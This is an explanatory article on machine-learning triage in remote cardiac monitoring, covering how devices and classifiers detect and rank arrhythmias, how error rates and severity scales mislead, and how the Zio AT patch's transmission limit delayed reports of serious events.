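# Machine-learning triage in remote cardiac monitoring: missed events, alert fatigue and clinician oversight

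## How remote cardiac monitoring works and where machine learning enters

Remote cardiac monitoring means recording a patient's heart signals outside hospital, usually as an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and sending them to people who can act on them. Doctors order it for patients who faint, feel palpitations or have had a stroke with no clear cause, because the arrhythmia (disturbance of rhythm) responsible may occur once a month and last a minute. Longer recordings detect more arrhythmias. Boriani, Brachmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Access and reimbursement of ambulatory cardiac monitoring across Europe* that, depending on the arrhythmia, the diagnostic yield was 11–48% in women and 26–59% in men after 48 hours, and 77–88% in women and 71–93% in men after 14 days.

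Longer recordings also produce more signal than people can comfortably read. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) covers 211,010 days of ECG from 14,606 American patients. Services therefore use software to triage recordings, or sort them by how soon someone must act on them. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to many thousands of recordings labelled by experts instead of writing rules for recognising an arrhythmia.

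### What each device keeps

A Holter recorder, a small box wired to electrodes on the chest, records every heartbeat for 24 to 48 hours, and an adhesive ECG patch does so for up to 14 days. With many patches, nobody looks at the signal until the test is over. The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* (Ikeda, Ashihara and colleagues, 2025) describes how the patient posts the device back to the company.

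Mobile cardiac telemetry adds a wireless link to a worn recorder. *Diagnostic Approaches to Cardiac Arrhythmias* suggests it for higher-risk patients and for when a clinician needs to know quickly. Devices differ in what they transmit. PocketECG, the device in the Johnson study, can record and transmit the ECG for up to 31 days. The Zio AT patch also records continuously, but it transmits only the events that the patient marks or its own algorithm detects, according to a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the manufacturer, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023). The full recording yields a report only after the patient stops wearing the patch. An event that the on-board algorithm misses can still appear in that report, but too late for anyone to treat it as urgent.

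An insertable cardiac monitor (ICM) is a small recorder placed under the skin of the chest. It works for up to five years but stores only a small part of the signal it senses. Medtronic's Reveal LINQ, for example, senses the heart continuously through two electrodes but stores ECG only when the patient activates it or the device detects an arrhythmia, according to its FDA clearance summary (2023). Each stored recording is called an episode. *The BIOMONITOR III Injectable Cardiac Monitor* reports that Biotronik's device can store 60 minutes in total, with at most 60 seconds for each automatic episode. New episodes can overwrite old ones before anyone has seen them. *Expert Consensus Statement*, a Japanese guideline on implanted devices (Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues, 2026), proposes automatic transmission to reduce this risk. Later review cannot recover a stretch of rhythm that the device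 never flagged. External loop recorders, which patients wear for up to 30 days, have the same limitation.

Pacemakers and implantable defibrillators treat the heart as well as monitor it. Most sense through leads inside the heart, and their signal is cleaner than an ICM's, which is cleaner than a wearable's, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues, 2025). These implants transmit on a schedule, when the patient starts a transmission, or automatically when a programmed alert condition occurs. In the TRUST trial of 1,339 patients with defibrillators, which Watanabe and colleagues summarise, the median time from an arrhythmia to a medical response was 1 day with daily automatic transmission and 35.5 days with clinic visits four times a year.

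Consumer smartwatches mainly measure the pulse with light (photoplethysmography), and many can also record a short ECG when the wearer starts one. The ECG measures the heart's electrical activity, while photoplethysmography measures the mechanical pulse that follows from it (*State of the art of mobile health technologies use*). For the watch ECG, *From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis in which algorithms correctly identified 86% of cases with atrial fibrillation and 94% of those without it, though results varied widely between studies. Home blood-pressure cuffs, pulse oximeters (which measure blood oxygen through the skin) and weighing scales give single readings rather than a heart trace that a clinician can inspect. These readings are useful mainly for following chronic conditions such as heart failure, where rapid weight gain can mean that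 the body is retaining fluid.

### The arrhythmias and how fast they harm

In atrial fibrillation (AF), the heart's upper chambers, the atria, quiver instead of beating, and the pulse becomes irregular. Blood can clot in the atria and travel to the brain; El-Medany and colleagues link AF to 20–30% of strokes caused by a blocked artery. The risk usually builds over months or years. Watanabe and colleagues report a higher risk from episodes as short as five minutes, but no clear relation in time between individual episodes and strokes. A new finding of AF therefore tends to require a decision on blood-thinning drugs within days, unless the heart is racing or the patient is unwell. Whether to prescribe them for short, silent episodes is unsettled. One recent trial found fewer strokes and other clots with apixaban than with aspirin, while another found no significant benefit from edoxaban. Both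 found more major bleeding with the blood thinner.

Supraventricular tachycardia (SVT) is a fast heart rhythm that starts above the lower chambers. It often causes palpitations and dizziness. It is rarely life-threatening in an otherwise healthy heart, but hours of it can strain a diseased one.

Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and body. A short run may go unnoticed, but a sustained one can reduce the heart's output within seconds or minutes and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and circulation stops. An FDA inspection record of the Zio AT's manufacturer includes a complaint that a patient died after this sequence, which ended in pauses and asystole, and that the prescribing clinic was not immediately notified.

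A pause is a long gap between heartbeats, and asystole is the absence of beats. A pause of several seconds can make a person faint and fall, and asystole that continues is cardiac arrest. In heart block, the electrical signal from the atria reaches the ventricles late or not at all. When no signal gets through (third-degree or complete block), the ventricles depend on their own slow back-up rhythm. Some patients tolerate this for a while, but the back-up rhythm can fail without warning, so complete block normally needs medical attention the same day.

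The dangerous rhythms are also rare. Saha, Rosemas and colleagues (2025), in *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions*, followed 12,020 people with a Reveal LINQ for an average of two years. They found AF in 37.9% and pauses in 24.3%, but ventricular fibrillation and the closely related polymorphic VT in under 1% of nearly every patient group. Most of the authors work for Medtronic, and the company's algorithms, rather than clinicians' reviews, were used to judge which tachycardias and pauses were real.

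Systems define arrhythmias differently, which matters when comparing their results. The Saha study counts AF lasting at least two minutes, pauses of at least three seconds, and VT of at least 16 fast beats, or about four seconds. Johnson and colleagues count AF as critical from 30 seconds, asystole from 3.5 seconds, and VT from ten seconds at 120 beats a minute or more. A seven-second run of VT is therefore a detection in the Saha study but a non-critical finding under Johnson and colleagues' definition.

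### One recording, from electrode to telephone call

Suppose a woman wearing a transmitting patch has twenty seconds of VT at three in the morning. The electrodes pick up her heart's voltage along with noise from muscle movement and poor skin contact. Software in the patch looks for R-waves, the tall spikes that mark each beat of the ventricles. Errors can start at this step. *Atrial Fibrillation Burden* explains that in ICMs, poor sensing of R-waves produces false pauses, false fast rhythms and false AF.

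The device then checks the rhythm against detection rules, some of which are simple. The BIOMONITOR III, for example, uses the rate and regularity of the R-waves. If the woman's rhythm meets the rule for VT, the patch marks an episode and sends it to the company's servers, usually through a phone or a dedicated transmitter. The timing depends on the product. A telemetry patch may send the episode within minutes. *Diagnostic yield of an insertable cardiac monitor in a large patient population* reports that the BIOMONITOR III transmits up to six ECG strips once a day. The S-Patch streams continuously to the patient's phone, but the phone uploads the recording only at the end of the test, according to the pilot study *Comparing the Feasibility of S-Patch vs 24-Hour Holter in Frail Older People*.

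On the server, a larger model can classify the signal again. In a British screening trial, *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, iRhythm's algorithm could recognise 13 arrhythmias as well as normal rhythm and noise. The company's technicians then reviewed the candidate findings and produced a report. A separate automatic alert covered arrhythmias that the trial team considered actionable. At the American testing facility in the Johnson study, technicians reviewed the whole recording, corrected beats that the algorithm had mislabelled, checked every stretch that the patient had marked, and chose the episodes for the physician's report.

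The physician decides what the episode means for the patient, and someone has to contact the patient. For implanted devices, these last steps usually fall to a hospital's device clinic, whose work includes triage, alert management, documentation and communication. *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management* (Varma, 2023) describes that work as often unstructured and short of resources. Even when data is transmitted quickly, an episode recorded at three in the morning may not be reviewed until the clinic opens. Watanabe and colleagues advise clinics to tell patients with implants that nobody reviews the data continuously, that the system is not an emergency service, and that they should seek care themselves if they have symptoms.

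### Three jobs for software

Machine learning can enter this chain at several points, and the job it does there determines what a mistake costs.

The first job is detecting events in the raw signal. DeepRhythmAI, the model that Johnson and colleagues tested, locates each heartbeat in the complete recording, classifies it and derives the rhythm from the sequence. The authors propose that it take over the technicians' work, with physicians confirming only the episodes it selects. Most of the recording would then pass without any human reader, and an arrhythmia that the model missed would leave no trace in the report. (Medicalgorithmics, the company that makes the model, employs some of the authors.)

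A filter has the narrower task of removing false detections from the episodes a device has already flagged, before a clinician sees them. Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI does this for the Reveal LINQ. According to the FDA clearance summary, the implant itself did not change, and validation tested whether the algorithms reduced false alerts for AF and pauses while keeping the true ones. Saha and colleagues cite validation results in which such filters removed 88.2% and 97.4% of false detections and preserved more than 99% of true ones. That 99% excludes any events the implant missed. If an implant flags 90 of 100 real events and the filter keeps 99% of those, about 89 of the 100 reach the clinic.

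Ranking puts cases in order of urgency. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes Sentinel, an AI agent that ranks readings from home blood pressure cuffs, oximeters and scales. Sentinel runs on a general-purpose language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and looks up the patient's records through 17 software tools. It assigns each reading one of four levels, from an emergency that needs contact within 60 minutes to a reading that needs no action. A ranking error merely delays review if the reading stays in the queue, but the lowest rank can also work as a filter. Antoun and colleagues describe an algorithm that sorts transmissions from implants into "safe", "caution" and "critical" and sends only the last two to a person, so nobody would review a dangerous episode wrongly ranked "safe".

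### Counting right and wrong answers

Evaluators compare the software's output with a reference, whatever task the software performs. The reference is usually adjudication, in which experts decide what the recording shows. Each case then falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. The counts below are invented and assume 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have ventricular tachycardia (VT).

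| | VT present | VT absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports VT | 95 true positives | 495 false positives | 590 |
| Software reports nothing | 5 false negatives | 9,405 true negatives | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the software reports, here 95 of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly leaves unreported, here 9,405 of 9,900, also 95%. Even with both at 95%, the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, is only 95 of 590, or 16%, so about five of every six alerts are wrong. The negative predictive value, the share of "nothing found" results that are right, is 9,405 of 9,410, or 99.95%.

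Both predictive values depend on how common the event is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients had VT, the same software would have a positive predictive value of 68% and a negative predictive value of 99.4%. Predictive values measured in a high-risk hospital population therefore do not apply to a screening programme.

A high negative predictive value is also easy to reach when events are rare. In the table above, software that never reported anything would have a negative predictive value of 99%. Its accuracy (the share of all answers that are right) would also be 99%, higher than the 95% for software that finds nearly every case. For VT of ten seconds or more, Johnson and colleagues found a sensitivity of 98.0% for DeepRhythmAI and 64.4% for technicians. Yet the technicians had the higher accuracy, 99.5% against 98.2%, and their negative predictive value was 99.7%, against 99.98% for the model.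 The model's higher sensitivity came with more false alarms, as 27% of its VT reports were right, compared with 68% of the technicians'.

Johnson and colleagues call the model safe to use alone partly because, across all critical arrhythmias, it exceeds a benchmark of 99% negative and 70% positive predictive value, taken from a blood test for heart attacks. The technicians also exceed it, at 99.1% and 82.7%, but their sensitivity is only 80.3%. Meeting the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of safety, since the technicians did so while missing about a fifth of the patients with a critical arrhythmia. Sensitivity is the first figure to check, along with what the study counted as one case. Johnson and colleagues recorded a miss only when every episode of an arrhythmia in a patient's whole recording had gone unreported.

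## Sorting heart signals by severity, and how the sorting goes wrong

The urgency of a recording depends on both the heart rhythm it shows and the patient. Software can identify the rhythm from the signal, but it may not have access to the patient's medical record. Severity scales differ mainly in how much they take the patient into account.

### Severity scales

The simplest scales use only the rhythm and its duration. Besides the limits already given for AF (30 seconds), asystole (3.5 seconds) and VT (ten seconds), Johnson and colleagues' critical list includes SVT lasting at least 30 seconds and third-degree heart block of any duration. Their non-critical group includes premature beats, pauses of 2 to 3.5 seconds, shorter runs of VT and SVT, and second-degree heart block, in which some signals from the atria fail to reach the ventricles.

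Two readers who agree on the rhythm and its length will agree on the level, which suits a research study. But the list does not rank the critical arrhythmias. Forty seconds of AF and forty seconds of asystole are both critical, although the AF can often wait for days and the asystole is a cardiac arrest. The study also did not separate the two types of second-degree block, even though type 1 is usually harmless and type 2 can progress to complete block.

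Clinics that follow implanted devices need severity levels that tell staff what to do. *Data deluge from remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Bawa, Kabra and colleagues, 2023) describes three levels used by Octagos Health, a company that reviews transmissions for American clinics. One author is affiliated with Octagos. A level 1 alert needs no action when it arrives, and the clinic receives a routine notification. A level 2 alert needs action that is not urgent, and Octagos sends an email and flags the transmission. A level 3 alert needs immediate action, and Octagos notifies both the physician and the patient. The levels also cover the device itself, so a battery that newly needs replacing is level 3.

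Technicians, not software, assigned these levels. Of 153,839 alerts from 32,721 patients, they rated 40% level 1, 49% level 2 and 11% level 3. Urgent alerts made up 25% of alerts from defibrillators and 6% of those from ICMs.

The two scales disagree about common events:

| Event | Johnson and colleagues | Bawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of AF in a patient never known to have it | Critical | Level 3 |
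| An hour of AF at a controlled heart rate in a patient on blood thinners | Critical | Level 1 |
| A pause of three seconds | Non-critical | Level 2 |
| A pause of eight seconds | Critical | Level 2 |
| A seven-second run of VT | Non-critical | Level 2 |
| One minute of VT | Critical | Level 3 |

The Octagos levels handle AF more sensibly because they include the patient's history and treatment, but they are weaker for slow rhythms. Every pause is level 2 whatever its length, so an eight-second pause, long enough to make a person faint, produces a semi-urgent email unless a technician adds an urgent flag by hand. Complete heart block has no separate entry, and an ICM would probably report it as a slow heart rate, which is level 1, or as a pause. A service should therefore test a published scale on its own worst cases before adopting it.

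In a newer scheme from Bawa's group, software labels each transmission "safe", "caution" or "critical". According to Antoun and colleagues, a transmission is "safe" when the software detects no abnormality, and the patient can then be reassured without a clinician's involvement. Transmissions at the other two levels go to a technician or nurse and then to a physician. Octagos (2026) cites the study in a press release for its Atlas software.

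Bawa, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Triaging Transmissions From Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, tested a similar division of work at 78 clinics. The software could dismiss a transmission, pass it to a technician or send it straight to the clinic. It dismissed 21% of 273,435 transmissions, including a third of those that carried an alert. Many such alerts are repeats, so a high dismissal rate does not by itself indicate danger. The researchers conclude that the software triaged more accurately than technicians. However, they checked accuracy by having an electrophysiologist review a random sample of about 15% of transmissions. That sample would be expected to include only about one in seven of any dangerous transmissions the software had wrongly dismissed.

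Severity levels can also be defined by deadlines. *From Days to Minutes*, the study of Sentinel, uses four levels: "emergency", with a 60-minute deadline; "urgent", with contact within 24 hours; "monitor", with review within 14 days; and a level for readings that need no action. Under these definitions, raters should not escalate a reading merely because the patient has many illnesses, long-uncontrolled disease or no recent contact with a clinician. Sentinel chooses the type of follow-up separately from the severity level, so a faulty cuff can lead to an equipment check instead of a medical call.

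A deadline makes a wrong severity level easy to recognise, because anyone can check whether the patient could safely have waited that long. These deadlines are for blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings, but 60 minutes would be far too slow for sustained ventricular tachycardia. A language model applying the definitions is also not fully consistent. When Sentinel rated 100 readings five times each, 83 received the same level every time.

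### The same episode in two patients

Two people's ICMs each record two hours of AF at an average of 85 beats a minute. The first is a 74-year-old woman who received her monitor after an unexplained stroke and has never been diagnosed with AF. The recording may explain the stroke, and her doctor will probably want to start a blood thinner within days. The second is a man of the same age who has had AF for years and already takes a blood thinner, so his recording changes nothing. The two traces could be identical, and software that uses only the trace would then have to give them the same level.

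*Clinical practice of continuous rhythm monitoring after embolic stroke of undetermined source* reports on 172 stroke patients with ICMs who were followed for a median of about three and a half years. Physicians reviewed every transmitted episode. Of 17,742 AF alarms, only 48, or about one in 370, were correct alarms that led to a new diagnosis. Another 16,573 came after the diagnosis, when doctors used them to follow the amount of AF and adjust treatment. The remaining 1,121 were false alarms in patients who had not yet been diagnosed, so before diagnosis, false alarms outnumbered correct ones by about 23 to 1.

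Software can use the medical record to tell such patients apart. In *Personalized and automated remote monitoring of atrial fibrillation*, Rosier, Mabo and colleagues (2016) tested a system that does this for people with pacemakers. The system extracts facts from the text of the patient's record. It applies medical rules to establish whether the patient takes a blood thinner and to calculate the CHA2DS2-VASc score, which estimates stroke risk in AF from age, sex and illnesses such as heart failure and diabetes. It then rates the importance of each AF alert. The system rated 1,783 alerts and cut notifications by 84%, and the researchers report that it preserved patient safety. But the alerts came from only 60 patients, too few to rule out an uncommon but serious error, and all of them concerned AF.

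### How a classifier works

Most of the errors below start at a particular step in the software. DeepRhythmAI is a useful example because Johnson and colleagues describe in detail how it was built. Suppose that it receives the twenty seconds of VT from the woman in the previous section, and that her heart was beating 160 times a minute.

The software first prepares the signal by selecting the ECG channels it needs, correcting the voltage scale and converting the recording to 300 measurements a second.

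Next, the software detects heartbeats and assesses signal quality. For each measurement, a neural network estimates the probability that it belongs to a QRS complex (the sharp deflection of a ventricular beat, which includes the R-wave) and the probability that the signal is readable. The software then applies cut-offs to these probabilities to list the beat times and the unreadable stretches. It should find about 53 beats in the woman's twenty seconds of signal.

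The software then classifies each beat with six models and averages their probabilities. Three models combine the trend in heart rate with the signal over a longer stretch, and the other three examine the shape of the waveform in a narrower window. Both views are useful because some rhythms are recognisable from their timing and others from the shape of single beats. AF, for example, shows up as irregularity over many beats, whereas a single normally conducted "capture" beat is enough to prove VT in a fast rhythm with wide beats.

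When two beats are more than two seconds apart, the output of a specialised asystole model replaces the average. The developers trained this model on 11,670 strips showing asystole or a similar stop in the heart's rhythm, and on 20,292 strips showing noise or electrode faults.

In the last step, the software identifies the rhythm from the sequence of beat labels. An unbroken run of 53 ventricular beats at 160 a minute is VT. Simple rules can then set the severity level. This run is critical because it lasts more than ten seconds at more than 120 beats a minute.

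Each step depends on the one before it. Three of the six models classify only the parts of the signal where the beat detector has found a QRS complex, so they cannot recover a beat that the detector missed. Small errors can also have large effects on the final severity rating. If the software mislabelled two beats in the middle of the woman's VT, the run would split into two of about nine and a half seconds each, and both would be rated non-critical unless the rules joined neighbouring runs.

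Anyone can inspect the final rules, but the neural networks are harder to check. Some products highlight the parts of the ECG that supposedly influenced a decision. El-Medany and colleagues warn that these highlights may not reflect how the model reached its answer and can change with noise. A plausible highlight is therefore poor evidence that the label is right.

### Undersensed beats

Undersensing means the device or software misses a real heartbeat. The most common result is a false pause. At 60 beats a minute, missing two beats in a row creates an apparent three-second gap, long enough for many ICMs to store a pause. A reader can usually spot the mistake because small R-waves continue at the expected times through the gap.

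Undersensing can also hide a dangerous rhythm. If a device registered only every other beat of VT at 160 beats a minute, it would calculate a rate of 80 and report nothing. Nobody would have a strip to check, so this error is much harder to find than a false pause.

Even very good beat detection misses some beats. El-Medany and colleagues cite a model that found 99.88% of beats in a standard research database. A heart that beats 70 times a minute produces about 100,000 beats a day, so at that rate the model would miss around 120 of them. Detection can be much less accurate on signals from worn devices. In another study they cite, R-wave detection on ECGs from an armband was 61% accurate before a neural network cleaned the signal and 92% accurate afterwards.

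The largest recent figures on false pauses come from a press release by Implicity (2026), which sells software for reviewing transmissions from implanted devices. For the analysis, presented at that year's European Heart Rhythm Association (EHRA) congress, an expert committee reviewed 2,659 episodes from 1,710 patients with ICMs from four manufacturers. Of the episodes the devices had labelled as pauses, 46.8% were false because of undersensed R-waves.

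The committee also judged whether each episode met guideline criteria for a clinically meaningful arrhythmia. The press release calls episodes that did not meet the criteria "non-actionable". The term describes what the ECG shows, not whether the alert changed the patient's care. In devices with the manufacturer's own AI, 32.9% of episodes were non-actionable and the committee could not decide on another 30.6%. In devices without AI, 45.4% were non-actionable and 20.1% were undecided.

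Subtracting both groups leaves 36.5% of episodes clearly meaningful with AI and 34.5% without it. Devices with AI sent fewer clearly false episodes but more doubtful ones, so the meaningful share was almost the same. The comparison involved different devices in different patients, so it cannot show how much of the difference the AI caused.

Implicity then tested a version of its own filter that the FDA had not yet cleared. The filter kept 98.3% of meaningful episodes from devices with AI and 94.3% from devices without it, so in the second group it removed about one meaningful episode in 18. It also removed 61.6% of non-actionable episodes in the first group and 75.6% in the second. The company reports that about 74% of the episodes the filter kept were meaningful.

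That last figure probably overstates the product's performance. If both analyses used the same episodes, the numbers are consistent only when the calculation leaves out episodes that the experts could not settle. For every 100 episodes from devices with AI, the filter would keep about 36 meaningful ones and 13 non-actionable ones, which gives 74%. But someone at the clinic has to read the doubtful episodes too. If those counted as non-actionable and the filter removed them at the same rate as the other non-actionable ones, the figure would fall to about 60%.

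### Noise and rhythm

Software raises a false alert when it mistakes noise from movement or a loose electrode for an abnormal rhythm. Rapid, irregular spikes can look like AF or VT, and a loose electrode can produce a flat line that looks like asystole. That is why DeepRhythmAI's asystole model needed so many examples of noise, and about a third of its asystole reports were still wrong.

Implanted leads can also cause false alerts. *Accurate machine learning classification of atrial high rate events* describes a neural network that sorts pacemaker and defibrillator alerts about fast atrial rhythms into true arrhythmia, noise and "physiological oversensing". In oversensing, the lead picks up a real electrical signal from the body that is not an atrial beat. Separating the two kinds of false alert is useful because noise can mean a damaged lead, while a change of settings may be enough to stop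 oversensing.

The opposite mistake, treating a real rhythm as noise, causes a miss. Once software marks a stretch as unreadable, it may never look for an arrhythmia there. Ventricular fibrillation is especially vulnerable to this mistake because it has no distinct QRS complexes and can resemble interference. Johnson and colleagues' list of critical arrhythmias has no separate class for it, so their results give little indication of how well the model would recognise it.

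Unreadable recordings are common enough to need their own rule. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes a test on 3,755 episodes from 370 patients with loop recorders. The algorithm could analyse only 2,821 of them and reclassified 43% of those as normal rhythm. It could not analyse the other 934, about a quarter of the total. Someone has to spend time reviewing such episodes, or any arrhythmia they contain will be missed. A report of "nothing found" should therefore state how many hours of signal the software could read, because a clear result is less reassuring if only ten hours of a 24-hour recording were readable.

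### Short and rare arrhythmias

A short arrhythmia gives the software few beats to judge. A device that needs 16 fast beats to detect VT will miss a run of 12, and one with a looser rule will report more false alarms. Brief runs of premature atrial beats are irregular and easily mistaken for AF. Filters can remove some of these false alarms. In another test described in the same review, a neural network filtered 1,500 episodes that loop recorders had labelled as AF. The share that was really AF rose from 53.9% to 74.5%, with negligible loss of true AF.

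Developers have few examples of rare arrhythmias to train on, and evaluators have few to test with. Johnson and colleagues wanted 500 strips for each of their five critical arrhythmias, taking at most one strip per patient from the model's findings and one from the technicians'. They ended with 2,240 strips instead of 2,500, so they ran out of cases for at least one arrhythmia in a collection of 14,606 patients. The model's developers had tried to make up for the shortage in training by creating artificial beats with rare features, which can help with variations they know about but not with those they have never seen.

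Software that detects a rare arrhythmia misses unusual forms of it. False detections can also outnumber real cases, even at a low false-positive rate, because real cases are so few. People who read the alerts soon notice the false ones, but misses may remain unknown for years, and a small test can easily contain no misses.

### Confusion between arrhythmias

Software can also detect an abnormal rhythm but give it the wrong name. VT usually has wide QRS complexes, but so does SVT when the signal travels through the ventricles by an abnormal route. Complete heart block can look like second-degree block in a short strip.

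The harm from misclassifying a rhythm depends on the severity scale. Under Johnson and colleagues' definitions, a minute-long episode of VT mistaken for SVT is still critical, and a physician will still see it. Under the Octagos levels, the same mistake could move the episode from level 3 to level 1 if the patient has a history of SVT. Mistaking complete block for second-degree block lowers the level under Johnson and colleagues' definitions too.

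When an evaluation scores each arrhythmia separately, mistaking one for another counts as both a miss and a false positive. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without counting confusions between critical arrhythmias as errors, and DeepRhythmAI's missed diagnoses fell from 3.2 to 2.3 per 1,000 patients. So in more than a quarter of its misses, the model had labeled the arrhythmia as a different critical one. Buyers should ask for a full table of which rhythms a product mistakes for which others, because a single sensitivity figure doesn't show how many missed arrhythmias were mislabeled and how many weren't reported at all.

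### Duration cut-offs

When severity levels depend on cut-offs, a small measurement error can put a signal in the wrong level. Johnson and colleagues accepted a label for a sustained fast rhythm if it overlapped the experts' label by at least 80%. That is reasonable for judging whether the software recognised the rhythm, but a 20% error can turn a 12-second run of VT into one of 9.6 seconds, below their ten-second limit for a critical arrhythmia.

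Minimum-duration cut-offs remain popular because very short detections are often false. Boston Scientific, which markets the BeatLogic classifier, reports that minimum durations improved the classifier's detection of AF and VT, citing a 2025 study by Srivastava and colleagues. Part of any such improvement arises because real arrhythmias shorter than the minimum no longer count as events to find.

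A cut-off error usually gives an episode the wrong severity level, but the episode is missed if the service does not report the lower level. A reviewer can look for these errors by listing the episodes that fall just below each cut-off. For instance, several nine-second runs of ventricular tachycardia within one minute are worth reviewing again.

### Unfamiliar devices and patients

A classifier's error rates may not hold for recordings that differ from those its developers used, a problem known as distribution shift. Moving an electrode is enough to cause it, because the device then measures the heart's voltage from another angle and records the same beat with a different shape. DeepRhythmAI's test used two standard ECG leads, II and III, from one make of recorder. Johnson and colleagues caution that the model may perform differently on other signals, and single-lead devices are becoming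 more common.

Claims of "external validation" need a closer look for this reason. El-Medany and colleagues distinguish between testing on another dataset and testing on another device. A second hospital may supply new patients but record them with similar equipment. Researchers also often simulate a wearable by taking one lead from a standard 12-lead hospital ECG, as Choi and colleagues did in 2025 for a model that predicts future AF. This method shows whether one lead holds enough information, but it leaves out the movement and poor skin contact that occur when people wear a device in daily life.

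Sangha and colleagues (2024) made the harder comparison in a study that El-Medany and colleagues also describe. Sangha's team trained a model on simulated single-lead signals from more than three million hospital ECGs, then tested it on 24,808 recordings from KardiaMobile, a handheld device, with cardiologists' labels as the reference. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen real case higher than a randomly chosen non-case, was 0.99 for second- or third-degree heart block and 0.91 for premature atrial beats. This is encouraging evidence that a model can transfer between devices. However, the study was retrospective and has appeared only as a conference abstract, and an AUC does not show how many false alerts a clinic should expect.

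Results from smartwatches are less uniform. In the pooled analysis of AF detection mentioned earlier, more than 93% of the variation in each figure reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. A clinic therefore cannot assume that the average applies to the watch its patients wear. An update to the watch's internal software can also change the signal after a successful test.

Accuracy may depend on the patient as well as the device. Antoun and colleagues expect more false AF alerts in people whose heart failure comes from a stiff heart rather than a weak one, because these patients often have extra beats and irregular conduction. Scarring from heart muscle disease can change the signal that a device senses, and people born with heart defects may have unusual anatomy or pacing. The review gives no error rates for these groups, and El-Medany and colleagues found that few studies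 of wearable ECGs systematically compare performance between demographic groups.

Ramanathan and Trayanova (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist*, list unrepresentative data and overfitting among the common failures of medical AI. An overfitted model has learned accidental features of its training data. Both problems can produce any of the three errors, and it is hard to predict which. One warning sign is a sudden change in the number of alerts after a clinic adopts a new device or a manufacturer updates an old one. A rise is easy to notice because staff have more to read, but a fall may look like an improvement. Staff can check whether it is one only by reviewing recordings that the software did not flag.

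### Missing clinical context

Software without the patient's history can identify a rhythm correctly and still assign it the wrong severity level. In Johnson and colleagues' study, neither the model nor the cardiologists who provided the reference readings knew the patient's age, sex or reason for monitoring, although the technicians did. The study therefore tested whether the model could identify a rhythm and cannot show whether it would judge urgency correctly for a particular patient.

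Access to patients' medical records varies. Bawa and colleagues report that Octagos could see only limited information, including whether a patient took a blood thinner, and that several other monitoring companies may have no access to records. Sentinel retrieved diagnoses, medicines, recent care and earlier readings for every case it rated.

When context is missing, the severity level is often too high, and clinics see a stream of correct alerts about AF they already know of. Incomplete context can also make the level too low, which is more dangerous. For example, a rule might lower the urgency of every AF alert in a patient with known AF, on the assumption that the patient is being treated. That is unsafe because a diagnosis of AF does not mean that the patient is protected from stroke. In *Device-detected atrial fibrillation in a large remote-monitored cohort*, 31% of the 1,704 patients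 who had an AF episode of six hours or more and an estimated stroke score of at least 2 were not taking a blood thinner at 12 months, though some may have had good reasons, such as a history of bleeding.

Rosier's system avoids that assumption by checking treatment as well as diagnosis, but it depends on an up-to-date record. If a patient stopped taking the blood thinner last month but the record still lists it, the software will rate a long episode of AF as unimportant, and the clinic will see no sign of a mistake.

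## Events lost in transmission and delivery

A patient's doctor can learn of an arrhythmia too late even if software recognises it correctly. The recording has to leave the device, cross one or two wireless links and reach an account that someone can open, and it can get stuck at any of these points. Evaluators usually measure a classifier's sensitivity on recordings that have already arrived, so it does not account for these losses.

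The best-documented example is the Zio AT, an iRhythm patch that transmits only selected events while the patient wears it. The FDA inspected the company's plant in Cypress, California, in the summer of 2022 and sent a warning letter in May 2023.

### The Zio AT's transmission limit

When the patch's algorithm detects an arrhythmia or the patient presses a button, the patch sends a strip of ECG over Bluetooth to a small box called a gateway. The gateway forwards the strip over the mobile network to iRhythm's monitoring centre, where technicians check it and report to the physician. Each patch can send at most 100 events triggered by the patient and 500 triggered by the algorithm. An earlier edition of iRhythm's *Clinical Reference Manual* attributes the limit to the need to save battery power, since patients wear the patch for two weeks without charging it.

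Once a patch reaches either limit, it stops sending events of that type. It keeps recording, but the unsent events appear only in the final report. A doctor who ordered the test to get a quick warning could wait a week or more to learn of them.

Physicians had little chance of knowing this. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023) objected that the labelling did not mention the limit or tell physicians what to do when a patch reached it. A small alert appeared on the physician's report as the patch neared the limit, with no explanation. Patients received no notice. Their booklet said that a working patch and gateway "do not flash or make noise", and according to the earlier manual, neither flashed at the limit. A patient whose patch had stopped sending automatic alerts would therefore have thought it was working normally.

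The inspection record, FDA (2022), lists 28 complaints that iRhythm had received since June 2019 about episodes serious enough to require notifying a physician that went unreported during wear because of the limit. The episodes included VT, pauses and complete heart block. Two patients died. One was the patient described earlier, whose physician had asked for immediate notification of VT and ventricular fibrillation but received it eight days afterwards. The other had complete heart block and asystole. A third patient lost consciousness during 32 minutes of sustained VT, and the report came a week later.

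These records show that the reports were late, but not that a prompt report would have saved either patient. Ventricular fibrillation kills within minutes, and the Zio AT is too slow to prevent such a death even when it works as intended. According to the current edition of iRhythm's *Clinical Reference Manual*, the median time from an event to a posted report is 53 minutes, and a quarter of reports take more than 82 minutes. The 32 minutes of VT would probably have ended before a report arrived. Still, a same-day report would have given the doctor the likely cause of the collapse a week sooner.

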